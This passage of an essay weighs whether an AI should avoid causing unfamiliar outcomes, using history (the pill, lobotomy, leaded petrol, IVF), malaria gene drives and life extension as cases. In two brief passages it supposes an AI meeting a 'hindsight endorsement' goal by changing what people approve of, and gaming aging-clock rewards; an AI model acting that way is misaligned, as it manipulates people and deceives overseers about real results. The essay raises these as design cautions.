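The pill changed society more than IVF has. US regulators approved it for contraception in 1960 on grounds of safety, and one of them told the New York Times that they had no choice as to the morality. In 1966 the president of the World Methodist Council warned that easy access would create "an evil brood of moral deterioration". About half a century after the pill's approval, 86% of Americans told Harris that its availability was good for society. By then it had helped change when people married and who went to work. *The Power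 of the Pill* (Goldin and Katz, 2002) linked young women's access to it with later marriage and more women entering careers such as law and medicine.

Lobotomy began in Portugal in 1935, when the neurologist Egas Moniz started treating mental illness by severing connections in the brain's frontal lobes. Asylums were overcrowded and had no effective drugs. Many patients became calmer and easier to look after, and Moniz shared the Nobel Prize for medicine in 1949. Surgeons had operated on tens of thousands of people by the time antipsychotic drugs arrived in the 1950s. Many of those patients had lost much of their initiative and emotional life, and some had died.

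Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923 because a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Several workers who made the compound died of poisoning the next year, but sales resumed after a brief pause and spread around the world. Governments took about fifty years to begin phasing it out, as evidence grew that even low levels of lead harm children's brains. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

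Two good outcomes and two bad ones show only that unfamiliar changes can turn out well or badly, not that half of them turn out well.

### The argument from history

People who oppose restricting unfamiliar outcomes can argue as follows:

1. Many past gains took people outside the conditions they knew and could judge.
2. People who live with those gains endorse them.
3. A rule against unfamiliar outcomes would have blocked them.
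4. So a similar rule today would probably block gains that people would later endorse.

Bailey makes a version of this argument in *Reason*. He thinks that once genetic changes can safely make children healthier, longer-lived and more intelligent, the public will eventually accept them, just as it accepted IVF.

IVF is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because its means were strange but its result, a baby, was very familiar. Even Kass conceded in 1979 that he could have no objection about parenthood and lineage if doctors used IVF only to give married couples a child of their own. An AI that measured the distance from each outcome to the nearest familiar condition would have allowed that use, whereas a rule against unfamiliar means would have blocked it.

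The pill is a much better example for the argument. Couples had limited their families for centuries, but a society where most women could reliably decide when to become pregnant was new. If an outcome-conservative AI had foreseen this in 1960, it would probably have held the pill back or asked permission, and many of the people it asked would have refused.

Leaded petrol is a difficult case for the opposing view. People wanted a smoother-running car, and lead poisoning has been familiar since antiquity. An AI that considered only how people would live might have found nothing strange about leaded petrol.

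### People whom the change has shaped

By 1979 Kass's opposition to IVF had weakened, and he now thought it enough if the risk to an IVF child was no greater than in ordinary reproduction. But he wasn't sure he should be pleased that his opposition had weakened, and wrote that he couldn't decide whether this came from greater understanding or from callousness and "the contempt of familiarity". The same doubt applies to anyone who comes to accept something after getting used to it.

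Philosophers call preferences that adjust to circumstances in this way "adaptive preferences." Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they must be sour. Similarly, people who can't escape a change may come to like it because disliking it is painful or pointless, and their children may never learn there was an alternative.

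L. A. Paul describes a related problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people what they couldn't have learned in any other way, and also change what they care about. Paul's main real-life example is having a child. Paul also imagines a person deciding whether to become a vampire, whose friends have become vampires and say that it's wonderful and that no human can understand it. The friends may be sincere, but they now have a vampire's tastes, and it isn't obvious why a human should choose by those tastes.

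This objection is serious, but it applies to judgments made before a change as well as after it. People who haven't lived through a change have preferences adapted to the world without it. If a woman in 1950 said she was content to have no reliable contraception, she too might have adapted to what was available. Adaptation therefore can't show that advance judgment is better than hindsight, but it is a reason to look for approval that adaptation doesn't easily explain.

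The case for IVF is quite strong by that standard, because the Americans who approved of it in August 1978 had had no time to adapt to it, and most of those who approve today have never used it. The case for the pill is less clear. It helped to change the sexual and family norms by which people now judge it, although women can stop taking it, and many who have lived both with and without it prefer to have the choice. A lobotomy patient's contentment was nearly worthless as evidence, because the operation could damage the ability to feel discontent.

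### Changes that nobody remembers

The argument from history also depends on which changes people remember. Suppose inventors try 100 unfamiliar changes, of which 20 turn out well and 80 badly. Everyone remembers the 20, because they become part of ordinary life. People abandon 70 of the 80 so early that only historians have heard of them. Anyone else looking back will count 20 successes and 10 failures and conclude that two thirds of unfamiliar changes are good, when the true figure is one fifth.

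These numbers are invented, and nobody has the full list needed to work out the real ones. Hindsight is also biased in the other direction, because good changes that someone blocked leave no satisfied users. In the 1970s the US government withheld federal money from IVF research, and Congress considered banning it. If every country had managed to stop the research, there would be no IVF children to count, and few people would see that as a loss.

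Counting successes would be misleading even with a complete list, because one failure can be large enough to outweigh any number of gains. The worst failures would also never appear on a list made in hindsight, since a change that killed everyone would leave nobody to condemn it. A good record with contraceptives and fertility treatments is therefore very little evidence about the risk that an unrestricted AI ends in catastrophe.

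### One baby at a time

IVF also started small. Doctors ran more than 60 tests on Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, before handing her to her mother, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Kiefer (2003), in *Gallup Brain*, put the worldwide total at a little over a million births after 25 years. If the first hundred children had been seriously ill, clinics could have stopped, and nearly everyone else would have lived as before. The slow start also gave clinics time to notice and correct the problem of multiple births.

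None of this answers Ramsey's objection, because those hundred children would still have been ill. A small trial limits how many people a mistake can hurt, but they still haven't consented to it. Each lobotomy also affected only one patient, but that patient could never undo it. Drivers could switch from leaded petrol, but nobody could collect the lead already in soil and children's bones. By the time the evidence was strong enough to force a ban, the exposure was worldwide.

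Some welcome changes, such as the industrial revolution, began less modestly and were irreversible before most people had an opinion about them. But for medical technologies at least, the record mostly supports trying unfamiliar things on a small scale, with someone watching and a way to stop. It gives much less support to an AI that delivers an unfamiliar change to everybody within a year.

### Predicting hindsight

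A designer deciding what an AI may do has to predict what people will endorse in hindsight, which is hard. Lobotomy's developer won a Nobel Prize in 1949, and a leading ethicist demanded a moratorium on IVF in 1971. Someone who relied on expert opinion at those times would have wrongly chosen lobotomy over IVF.

The accepted changes refute the view that strangeness alone justifies refusing a change for good. They also give some reason to discount disgust that comes with no account of who would be hurt. But a designer can't learn from them whether a particular new proposal will be another IVF or another lobotomy. Past endorsement helps answer that question only if the earlier change resembles the new one in the ways that matter, and if the people who endorsed it could still think clearly, knew about the harms and had a real chance to give it up. For decades, most users of leaded petrol didn't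 know about the harms, so their approval showed little beyond how well their cars ran.

Giving an AI the goal of doing whatever people will endorse in hindsight would be dangerous. Goodhart's law applies again, because the AI can meet that goal by improving people's lives or by changing what they approve of. Nearly everyone who took the pill that stops people from grieving might be glad they did, partly because they could no longer feel what they had lost, and the AI would count this as a success.

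The obvious way to fix the test is to count only the approval of people whom the change hasn't altered. But if the change reaches everyone at once, the only such people are those who lived before it, and they can only endorse it in advance. To get more than advance approval, the AI would have to let some people try the change first while others, still living in the old way, could see how the first group fared.

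## Eradicating malaria: a familiar goal with a choice of means

Nobody needs a trial group for a change if a large part of humanity already lives with the result. By the 1950s, for example, most Europeans and North Americans lived without smallpox, so people elsewhere didn't have to guess what life without it would be like.

The main form of smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught it, and left most survivors scarred and some blind. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet virologist, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate it, and WHO's members agreed the next year. The campaign had little money until 1967, when smallpox was still infecting 10 to 15 million people a year.

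The original plan for eradicating smallpox was to vaccinate at least 80% of the population in every affected country. Then workers in Nigeria, who were short of vaccine, tried finding each outbreak quickly and vaccinating only the people around it. This stopped the disease with far fewer doses, and other countries copied it. The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, who fell ill in October 1977 and recovered. An independent commission certified the eradication in December 1979, and WHO's assembly accepted its finding in May 1980.

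Ordinary life went on much as before after smallpox was eradicated, so an enormous benefit can arrive without making the world strange. Someone born in 1985 has no vaccination scar and probably never thinks about the disease.

Malaria is harder to eradicate than smallpox, which infected only humans, gave them an obvious rash and left survivors immune for life. Malaria parasites can live in people who have no symptoms, infect the same person many times and spread through mosquitoes. In 1955, WHO began a campaign to eradicate malaria, relying mainly on the insecticide DDT, but it gave up on the global goal in 1969.

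### Nets, drugs and vaccines

There were 282 million malaria cases and 610,000 malaria deaths in 2024, according to UN News (2025), which summarizes WHO's *World Malaria Report 2025*. There were 273 million cases the year before. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* reports that Africa bears 95% of the burden and that children under five account for about three quarters of the continent's malaria deaths.

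Malaria used to be common across much of Europe, Asia and the Americas. The United States eliminated it in the early 1950s. China had as many as 30 million cases a year in the 1940s, and WHO certified it malaria-free in 2021. By April 2026, 47 countries had been certified, according to WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026). A malaria-free Burkina Faso would be new to its people, but in this respect it would be like China or Italy. An AI that measured the distance to the nearest familiar condition would therefore have no reason to hold back from eradicating malaria there.

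Countries have mostly used ordinary tools against malaria, and these are still improving. Seasonal preventive drugs reached 54 million children in 2024, up from 0.2 million in 2012, according to Outlook India's *Drug Resistance Threatens Hard-Won Gains*. Twenty-five countries now use malaria vaccines, which WHO first recommended in 2021. WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025) credits these tools and better nets with helping to prevent 170 million cases in 2024.

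Burkina Faso shows how fast malaria control can work. allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026) reports that cases fell by 32% between 2024 and 2025, to about 7.3 million, and deaths by 44%, to just under 2,000. The article also says that deaths among children under five fell by almost 60%, but its own figures show a fall of about 41%, from about 2,200 to 1,300. These are reported deaths, and many malaria deaths go unreported.

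The weakness of this route is that people have to keep paying for it. Nets wear out, and each new group of children needs drugs and vaccines. Think Global Health reports that malaria programs had $3.9 billion in 2024 against a target of $9.3 billion. Mosquitoes are also becoming resistant to insecticides, and parasites to drugs. Between 2023 and 2024, cases rose by 2.9 million in Ethiopia and 1.9 million in Madagascar.

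### How a gene drive spreads

A gene drive would keep working without annual campaigns. It is a piece of DNA that is passed to far more offspring than an ordinary gene, so releasing a fairly small number of mosquitoes that carry it could in principle change a whole wild population.

Mosquitoes, like people, have two copies of most genes and pass one copy to each offspring. If a mosquito with one modified copy mates with a wild one, about half their offspring inherit the modification. A gene that neither helps nor harms its carriers therefore tends to stay as rare as it started.

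In a typical gene drive, the inserted DNA contains instructions for Cas9, an enzyme that cuts DNA, and for a guide molecule that directs the enzyme to one particular place. The process has three steps:

1. A mosquito inherits the drive from one parent and an ordinary copy of the same stretch of DNA from the other.
2. In the cells that will become its eggs or sperm, Cas9 cuts the ordinary copy.
3. The cell repairs the cut by using the other chromosome as a template, and so copies the drive into the gap.

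Both chromosomes now carry the drive, and nearly all the offspring inherit it. The same thing then happens in the offspring.

Let p be the share of gene copies in the population that carry the modification, and d the chance that a mosquito with one modified copy passes it on. If mosquitoes mate at random and the gene does no harm, the share in the next generation is

p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p)d

With ordinary inheritance d is 1/2, and the formula reduces to p′ = p. With a perfect drive d is 1, and p′ = 1 − (1 − p)². Starting from 1%, the two cases look like this:

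| Generation | Ordinary gene | Perfect drive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 4% |
| 4 | 1% | 15% |
| 6 | 1% | 47% |
| 8 | 1% | 92% |

A gene drive can spread even if it harms the mosquitoes that carry it. When the drive is still rare, almost every carrier has only one copy, and the drive's share grows by a factor of about 2(1 − s) per generation, where s is the fraction of offspring that carriers lose because of it. The drive therefore spreads as long as carriers lose fewer than half their offspring. Natural selection would quickly remove an ordinary gene that did so much damage.

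Researchers can use this to make a population collapse. In 2018 a team at Imperial College London reported putting a drive into *doublesex*, a gene that controls sexual development, in *Anopheles gambiae*, one of Africa's main carriers of malaria. Males with the drive can breed normally, and females with one copy can still lay eggs. Females with two copies are sterile and can't bite. The drive spreads easily at first because few females have two copies. Once most do, the population crashes.

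The team put 600 mosquitoes in each of two cages. In each cage, 150 were males with one copy of the drive, so 12.5% of the gene copies carried it. The drive reached every mosquito after 7 generations in one cage and 11 in the other. Both populations died out one generation later, which matches the 8 to 12 generations reported in Science News' *Who decides whether to use gene drives against malaria-carrying mosquitoes?*. In 2021 researchers reported a similar collapse within a year in much larger cages in Terni, Italy, where the mosquitoes could behave more naturally.

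Another kind of drive would leave the mosquitoes alive but stop them from transmitting malaria. Scientists in Tanzania, working with Imperial, have engineered mosquitoes with malaria-blocking traits that a drive could spread. Think Global Health reports that in contained tests, these mosquitoes hindered the development of parasites circulating locally.

These are strong results, but a cage has no dry season and holds far fewer mosquitoes than the wild, so a resistant mutation has fewer chances to appear. The team chose its target in *doublesex* partly because most mutations there would break the gene, which should make resistance less likely. Even a perfect drive against *Anopheles gambiae* would not eliminate the other mosquito species that carry malaria.

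### Field plans and votes

No one has released gene-drive mosquitoes in Africa. Target Malaria, a research consortium that includes the Imperial team, spent years preparing for staged tests in Burkina Faso. In August 2025 it released a small number of mosquitoes there that were engineered to have mostly male offspring but carried no gene drive. Regulators and the local community had approved the project, but the national authorities ordered it to suspend its work that same month. Target Malaria still works in Uganda but plans no releases at present. Equatorial Guinea is considering gene drives with researchers from the University of California.

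International rules call for caution but do not ban gene drive releases. GMWatch (2016) published a call by campaigners for a global moratorium, arguing that gene drives could irreversibly harm wildlife. The member countries of the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed to something weaker in a 2018 decision, *Synthetic biology*. It called on governments to consider releases, even experimental ones, only after they had assessed the risks of the particular release, prepared measures to limit harm and, where appropriate, sought the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities. Mahapatra (2018) reported this as the UN putting the brakes on gene drives, while Moloo (2018), a critic of Target Malaria, considered it a compromise with supporters of a moratorium.

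Later votes have moved slightly towards case-by-case testing. In 2024 the convention's members adopted voluntary guidance on assessing the risks, which the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *CBD COP 16 Outcome statement* (2024) praised as balanced. In October 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature rejected a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species and adopted a policy on synthetic biology, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Reactions as IUCN Congress votes to adopt Policy on Synthetic Biology*. The union's members include governments and conservation groups, but its votes don't bind governments.

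The argument continued in 2026 as negotiators prepared for the convention's October conference in Yerevan. In their draft, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026), they still disagreed about whether to "remind" or "urge" countries to take a precautionary approach, and whether to set up another expert group, which might have studied the use of AI in synthetic biology. Third World Network (2026), which is critical of the technology, complained that people with vested interests were promoting unverified benefits. Target Malaria's *CBD SBSTTA-28* emphasized how often delegates had defended case-by-case assessment. In Yerevan, countries adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on the risks of modified organisms, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

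### The price of ruling out gene drives

A country can stop using nets and vaccines if it changes its mind. A successful gene drive would alter or remove a wild species across much of a continent, and nobody has a proven way to reverse it. Researchers have proposed drives that fade after some generations and second drives that would overwrite the first, but neither would necessarily restore what was there before.

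Staged approval is also harder for a gene drive than for IVF, because mosquitoes cross borders. A village that agrees to a trial may be deciding for its neighbors too. An isolated island would be a better place to start, but even there some mosquitoes might escape.

However, irreversible changes to wild species aren't always objectionable. The smallpox campaign wiped out a virus everywhere outside laboratories, and hardly anyone regrets it. Eradicating malaria with drugs and vaccines would also wipe out the parasites that cause it in humans. The case against a gene drive therefore has to rest on what else depends on the mosquito, and on the chance that the drive spreads to closely related species that the mosquito interbreeds with. *Anopheles gambiae* is one of about 3,500 mosquito species, and no known animal relies on it alone for food. This is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than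 a field test would provide.

An outcome-conservative AI would therefore readily accept a gene drive if its makers counted only human lives as part of the outcome, but it would need permission if they also counted wild species.

Even a rule that blocked the gene drive completely would leave the AI free to pursue eradication by other methods, so the rule might only delay it. But if those methods took ten years longer and malaria kept killing 610,000 people a year, 6.1 million people would die during the delay. A drive with an even chance of saving those ten years would save about three million lives on average. That seems a strong reason to accept the loss of one mosquito species, though critics of gene drives doubt that the damage would stop at one species and that the benefit would come.

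The ordinary route may also never eradicate malaria, in which case the rule would mean giving up much more. Rosen (2026) argues in *Mosquitoes are a choice* that the technology to eradicate mosquito-borne disease already exists and that people need the courage to use it. If so, eradication now mostly requires political will, which an AI cannot invent.

### What AI can add by ordinary means

AI could shorten the delay by improving the ordinary tools. One promising approach is to design proteins that attach to a chosen target, such as part of a parasite, as antibodies do. In a trial in Mali, one injection of an antibody against the malaria parasite prevented about three quarters of malaria illness in children during the following six months.

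AI models already help researchers design such proteins. Even a low success rate can be useful, because laboratories can test many designs at once. If each design independently had a 10% chance of binding its target, a batch of 20 would contain at least one that bound about 88% of the time. A medicine must also reach the right part of the body, do something useful there and prove safe in clinical trials.

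AI has also become very good at diagnosing patients, at least in simulations. In June 2025 Microsoft AI released a study of MAI-DxO, an AI system that asks questions and orders tests before giving a diagnosis. On simulated versions of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right up to 85.5% of the time. Physicians were right about 20% of the time, but they worked without the outside resources they could use in practice.

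The journal's cases are also much harder than most that doctors see, and the study didn't measure whether real patients recovered. Better diagnosis would probably help less with malaria than with many other diseases, because health workers already have cheap rapid tests and many of the children who die don't reach treatment in time.

AI can help design protein drugs and diagnose disease without giving patients an unfamiliar kind of life. Even if the machine is very strange, the patients it helps can return to the lives they had before. A restricted AI could therefore contribute a lot to medicine, though this doesn't show that it could cure most diseases soon.

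### Cures that change more than the disease

Most diseases resemble malaria in that a cure gives the patient a kind of life healthy people already lead. This can be true even when the treatment is very new. In 2023 regulators in Britain and the United States approved Casgevy, a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease. Doctors take blood stem cells from the patient, edit them so that they produce a form of hemoglobin people normally make before birth, and put them back. Patients don't pass the edit on to their children, and if the treatment works, they stop having attacks of severe pain.

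A germline change is different. It is an edit to an egg, sperm or embryo that later generations can inherit. Sickle cell disease shows the danger. People with two copies of the sickle variant have the disease, but one copy gives considerable protection against severe malaria. Removing the variant from every embryo in 1900 would have prevented a terrible disease but left millions of children more vulnerable to malaria. In a world without malaria, the same edit would look much better. Most scientists still oppose using germline editing to make babies.

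In embryo selection, parents using IVF choose among unedited embryos, any of which they might have had by chance. When they avoid an embryo that would develop a fatal childhood disease, the child they have lives a familiar life. Selecting for height or predicted intelligence also produces children within the familiar range, at least to begin with. But if most parents did so for several generations, the population could become quite unlike any that has existed, and an AI that judged one child at a time would miss this change.

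Changes to mood and character are harder still to classify. A drug that lifts someone out of depression may return them to how they used to feel. But the psychiatrist Peter Kramer described patients in *Listening to Prozac* (1993) who became more confident and sociable on the drug than they had ever been. Many people are confident and sociable, so such a life is familiar in general, though the patient's husband or wife may find the change unfamiliar. A drug that made everyone happier than anyone has ever been would create a life unlike any people know.

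In these cases, it makes more sense to ask what life a change would lead to, for the person and for everyone else, than whether it is a treatment, which restores normal human functioning, or an enhancement, which goes beyond it. If a designer allowed treatment but forbade enhancement, vaccines would be hard to classify. People aren't naturally immune to smallpox before they are exposed to it, so the smallpox vaccine arguably enhanced them. The rule would also give too much power to whoever decides what counts as a disease. The American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, and some deaf people object to cures for deafness because they see themselves as a community with its own language.

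Even ordinary cures could add up to something new. Someone who survives cancer at 75 may die of heart disease at 82, and someone who survives both may get Alzheimer's. If AI cured these diseases one after another, each cure would give an old person the health that some people of that age already have. After enough cures, people might live to ages nobody has reached.

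## Slowing or ending aging

Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 at 122, had the longest life on record. Whether AI should help people live past that age depends on which of three outcomes is meant.

In one scenario, people stay healthy for longer but still die within today's maximum lifespan of about 120 years. In a second, lifespan doubles, and the average person lives to about 150. In a third, nobody ages, meaning the risk of dying stops rising as people get older. At present it doubles every seven or eight years of adult life. People who didn't age would still die of accidents, infections and violence. But someone who always had a one in 1,000 chance of dying in the next year, roughly the risk of a young American adult, would live another 1,000 years on average.

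### Is 150 "on trend"?

Average lifespans nearly doubled over the last century, so Amodei calls a lifespan of 150 "on trend" if AI delivers another century of progress. He accepts that slowing aging is biologically different from preventing early deaths, but he gives more weight to the trend because any smooth trend in something complex combines very different parts. He also notes that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, and that some turtles live for 200 years. Living to 150 might then give people enough time to benefit from further advances and live as long as they want. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, he called a doubling of lifespans "not at all crazy", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*.

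The trend looks much less favorable when measured in years instead of doublings. *In Methuselah's Mould*, by the demographer James Vaupel, says that life expectancy has risen by 2.5 years per decade since 1840, and that it could reach 100 in six decades "but not 500". A century at that pace would add 25 years. Even repeating the twentieth century's gain of 35 years would raise the average from 75 to only 110.

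That may still be too generous, because the old source of gains, saving young lives, is running out. Saving a newborn may add 80 years to a life, while saving an 85-year-old may add six. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) forecasts how long people born between 1939 and 2000 will live in 23 rich countries. For people born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each successive birth year. At that pace, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. All six forecasting methods gave a slower pace, between 0.22 and 0.29 years, and no generation averaged 100 under any of them.

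In Switzerland, 54% of the slowdown came from children under five, whose death rates researchers didn't have to forecast. When Andrade and colleagues assumed that future death rates would fall twice as fast as forecast, the Swiss gain rose only from 0.20 to 0.32 years. When they tested their methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, some methods predicted too little improvement, but generally not by enough to explain the whole slowdown.

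S. Jay Olshansky, a public health researcher, predicted in 1990 that average life expectancy was very unlikely to exceed 85. In *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (2024), he and his colleagues examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight longest-lived countries, Hong Kong and the United States. They defined radical life extension as a rise in life expectancy of about 0.3 years per calendar year. Life expectancy gains had slowed almost everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*. University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing* puts the average total gain in the longest-lived populations at six and a half years.

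*Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, by Olshansky and colleagues, reports that raising women's life expectancy from 88 to 89 would require cutting their death rates by 20.3%, and that a life expectancy of 110 would require curing or eliminating most major causes of death. Across the populations studied, about 5% of girls and 2% of boys born recently can expect to reach 100. According to *Ethics of a long life*, some other experts expect half of the children now born in Europe to reach that age.

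Gains in life expectancy have slowed more in some places than in others. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, compared 450 regions of Western Europe. In the tenth of regions where men live longest, male life expectancy rose by 90 days a year in the 1990s and 77 in the 2010s. In the bottom tenth, the gain fell from 129 days to 59. So part of the slowdown comes from places falling behind rather than from a biological limit. But at 77 days a year, or about two years per decade, even the leading regions would need roughly three centuries to reach a life expectancy of 150.

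A better reply, from biologists, is that old death records can't show what would happen if someone learned to slow aging itself. Aubrey de Grey, a prominent advocate of life extension, complained that Olshansky's paper gave solid evidence that large gains require such breakthroughs but no reason to call them implausible. Steven Austad, a biologist who bet Olshansky in 2000 that someone already alive would reach 150, says the paper doesn't affect the bet. Olshansky calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" and wants more research on slowing aging.

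The two sides agree that ordinary medicine won't get people to 150. Amodei's forecast may come true, but it isn't "on trend". It depends on a new kind of medicine, and the twentieth century is weak evidence about whether that medicine will work.

### The first trials

Partial reprogramming, which aims to return old cells to a younger state, has only just reached people. In June 2026 Life Biosciences, a company in Boston, announced that it had treated the first patient in a trial. Ledford (2026) explains in *World-first* that a virus carries three genes into nerve cells at the back of the eye, and the patient switches the genes on by taking an antibiotic. A cell pushed back too far could lose its function or become cancerous, and the eye is a relatively safe place to start.

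The trial will treat up to 12 people with glaucoma, a disease that can cause blindness. The first three tolerated the first dose level well, according to The Biotech Times' *Life Biosciences reports Phase 1 ER-100 data in glaucoma* (2026). This is encouraging, but results from three patients provide little evidence about safety and none about lifespan. The company says it isn't yet attempting to rejuvenate the whole body.

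Trials of older drugs have also been slow. Rapamycin lengthens the lives of mice, but in the PEARL trial, published in 2025, a year of low weekly doses didn't reduce deep belly fat, the trial's main measure. The TAME trial would test whether metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, can prevent heart disease, cancer and cognitive decline in healthy older adults, according to Michigan Public's *A cheap drug may slow down aging* (2024). Its organizers have spent years seeking funding.

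Testing whether a drug makes people live longer would take decades, so researchers want a faster measure. One candidate is the aging clock, which estimates a person's biological age from, for example, the proteins in their blood. *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* (Garth, 2026) reports that six clocks detected a younger biological age in a trial of rentosertib, a drug that AI helped discover, in patients with a disease that scars the lungs. But the disease itself may make patients' blood look older. If so, the drug could lower the clocks' estimates by treating the lungs, without slowing aging.

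Goodhart's law makes this a serious problem for AI. An AI rewarded for turning back aging clocks might find drugs that change the right proteins but leave people aging as before. Amodei guesses that measures of aging that nobody can game may be the most important thing researchers still need. He admits that even if researchers double the human lifespan within a decade, they may not know by then that they have done it.

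### What an extra year is worth

Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021), in *The economic value of targeting aging*, put a price on longer life with a method that governments use to evaluate safety rules. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,150 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $11.5 million to prevent one expected death. Scott and colleagues use $11.5 million as the average value of an American adult's life between the ages of 25 and 65. In simplified form, they then divide the value of life at age a among the years that remain:

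V(a) = sum over future ages t of v(t) × S(t) / (1 + r)^(t − a)

Here v(t) is the value of a year at age t, which depends on health, spending and leisure. S(t) is the chance of living to that age, and r is an interest rate that makes distant years count for less. A treatment is worth the amount by which it raises V. For a 40-year-old, the model gives these values:

| What the treatment adds | First extra year | Tenth extra year |
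|---|---|---|
| Length of life, with health declining as now | $199,400 | $149,100 |
| Healthy years, with length of life unchanged | $429,700 | $331,600 |
| Both, through slower aging | $333,900 | $286,300 |

Scott and colleagues name the first case after the Struldbruggs in *Gulliver's Travels*, who can't die but keep decaying, the second after Dorian Gray, and the third after Peter Pan. Across the US population, slower aging that added one year of life expectancy would be worth $37.6 trillion, including $7.9 trillion to people not yet born. Ten years would be worth $366.8 trillion. *International gains to achieving healthy longevity*, a follow-up by Scott, Ashwin and colleagues, puts the benefit of one extra year at 4 to 5% of GDP annually in a range of countries.

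These figures partly support both sides of the argument about restriction. Healthy years within a normal lifespan are the most valuable, and people already know what they are like. But the value of further years falls slowly. The thirtieth year of slower aging, which would take the 40-year-old's expected age at death to about 110, is still worth $189,600. In the model, healthy years don't suddenly become worthless at 120, so an AI that stopped extending lives at that age could forgo a great deal of value.

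However, the model assumes that very old people will want what people want now, though nobody has yet lived that long. It also leaves out the burden that one person's long life might place on everyone else.

### How long people want to live

In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked 2,012 American adults about treatments that would let the average person live to at least 120. 38% wanted such a treatment and 56% didn't, but 68% thought most other people would. About half thought these treatments would be bad for society. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years. When Pew asked Americans in 2025 how long they wanted to live, the average answer was 91.

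Pew's 2013 question was about living many more years, with no guarantee of good health, and that guarantee seems to matter a lot. In *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public* (2016), Donner, Fortney and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people and found that about 80% wanted to live to 120 or beyond if they could be sure of staying physically and mentally healthy, and fewer did without that assurance. National differences or wording may matter too, since 59% of Canadians in a 2013 survey by Dragojlovic said they would want to live to 120 if science made it possible.

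Some people would reject the third outcome even if it came with good health. In *Who wants to live forever?*, Barnett and Helphrey (2021) asked American adults of different ages whether they would take a treatment that let them live forever at an age of their choice. About a third said they would, and about four in ten said they wouldn't.

These answers show whether people endorse a longer life before they have experienced one, and people may be choosing ages close to the longest lives they have seen. The biologist David Sinclair told the Tampa Bay Times (2021) that people called cancer and heart disease "natural" a century ago but would not accept that from a doctor today. He asks why they accept it for aging. That is a good reply to the objection that a long life is unnatural, but people can have other reasons for not wanting one.

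### Boredom and purpose

In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that living forever would be bad even for someone in perfect health. The title comes from a play by Karel Čapek about a woman who takes an elixir and stays 42 for 300 years. By the end she is cold and indifferent to everything, and she refuses another dose.

According to Williams, what he called categorical desires, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up, give people a reason to go on living. A desire for food doesn't, because people want food only on the assumption that they will be alive. If the woman's character stays the same, she will eventually have done everything that someone like her could care about. If her character keeps changing, she may find new things to want, but it isn't clear why she should care now about satisfying the desires of someone so different.

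John Martin Fischer answered the first half of this argument in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994). Some pleasures leave little desire to repeat them, like climbing a mountain only to prove that one can. Others, such as music, food, sex and prayer, stay rewarding if people don't have them too often. The second half of the argument seems to count against wanting even an ordinary long life. Most people of 70 care about very different things from those they cared about at seven, but this hardly shows that the child had no reason to want to grow old. Gradual change seems acceptable if each stage of life makes sense to the person in the stage before it.

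Samuel Scheffler raises a separate worry in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), that people value things partly because their time is limited. Someone with endless time could put off every choice and would risk little by choosing wrongly. This may be true of immortality, but people who merely didn't age could still die tomorrow, lose a friend or miss a chance for good.

Neither argument is a strong objection to a lifespan of 150. Williams himself thought most people die too early, and Čapek's character was well over 300. People who grew bored could also stop taking the treatment.

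In 2026, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated how much risk from AI people might accept for longer lives. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he considers a more extreme case, a "solved world" in which technology can do everything better than people can. Paid work loses its point first, followed by many hobbies and chores. Nobody needs to exercise if a pill makes them just as fit, or to practice the piano if a machine can give them the skill directly.

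Bostrom thinks boredom would be easy to remove, because people could alter their own minds. The remaining question is whether their lives would deserve their interest. He answers that pleasure and rich experience don't need a further purpose, and that people can do things for their own sake. They can also set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. Some purposes might require a human, such as keeping a promise to a dead parent or taking part in a tradition.

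This is a plausible picture of a good life, and retired people already live parts of it. But if people who had removed their boredom said that living for 1,000 years was wonderful, they would be as hard to trust as people who had taken the pill against grief.

### Power, pensions and families

Longer lives could be good for each person and still cause problems for society. Death now removes people who would never have given up their positions. Francisco Franco ruled Spain until he died at 82, and democracy followed within a few years. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that after 452 leading life scientists died early, papers in their fields by researchers who hadn't worked with them rose by about 8%. Term limits can make presidents and perhaps professors step down, but a dictator who didn't age could ignore them for centuries,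 and no country limits how long a person can keep a fortune.

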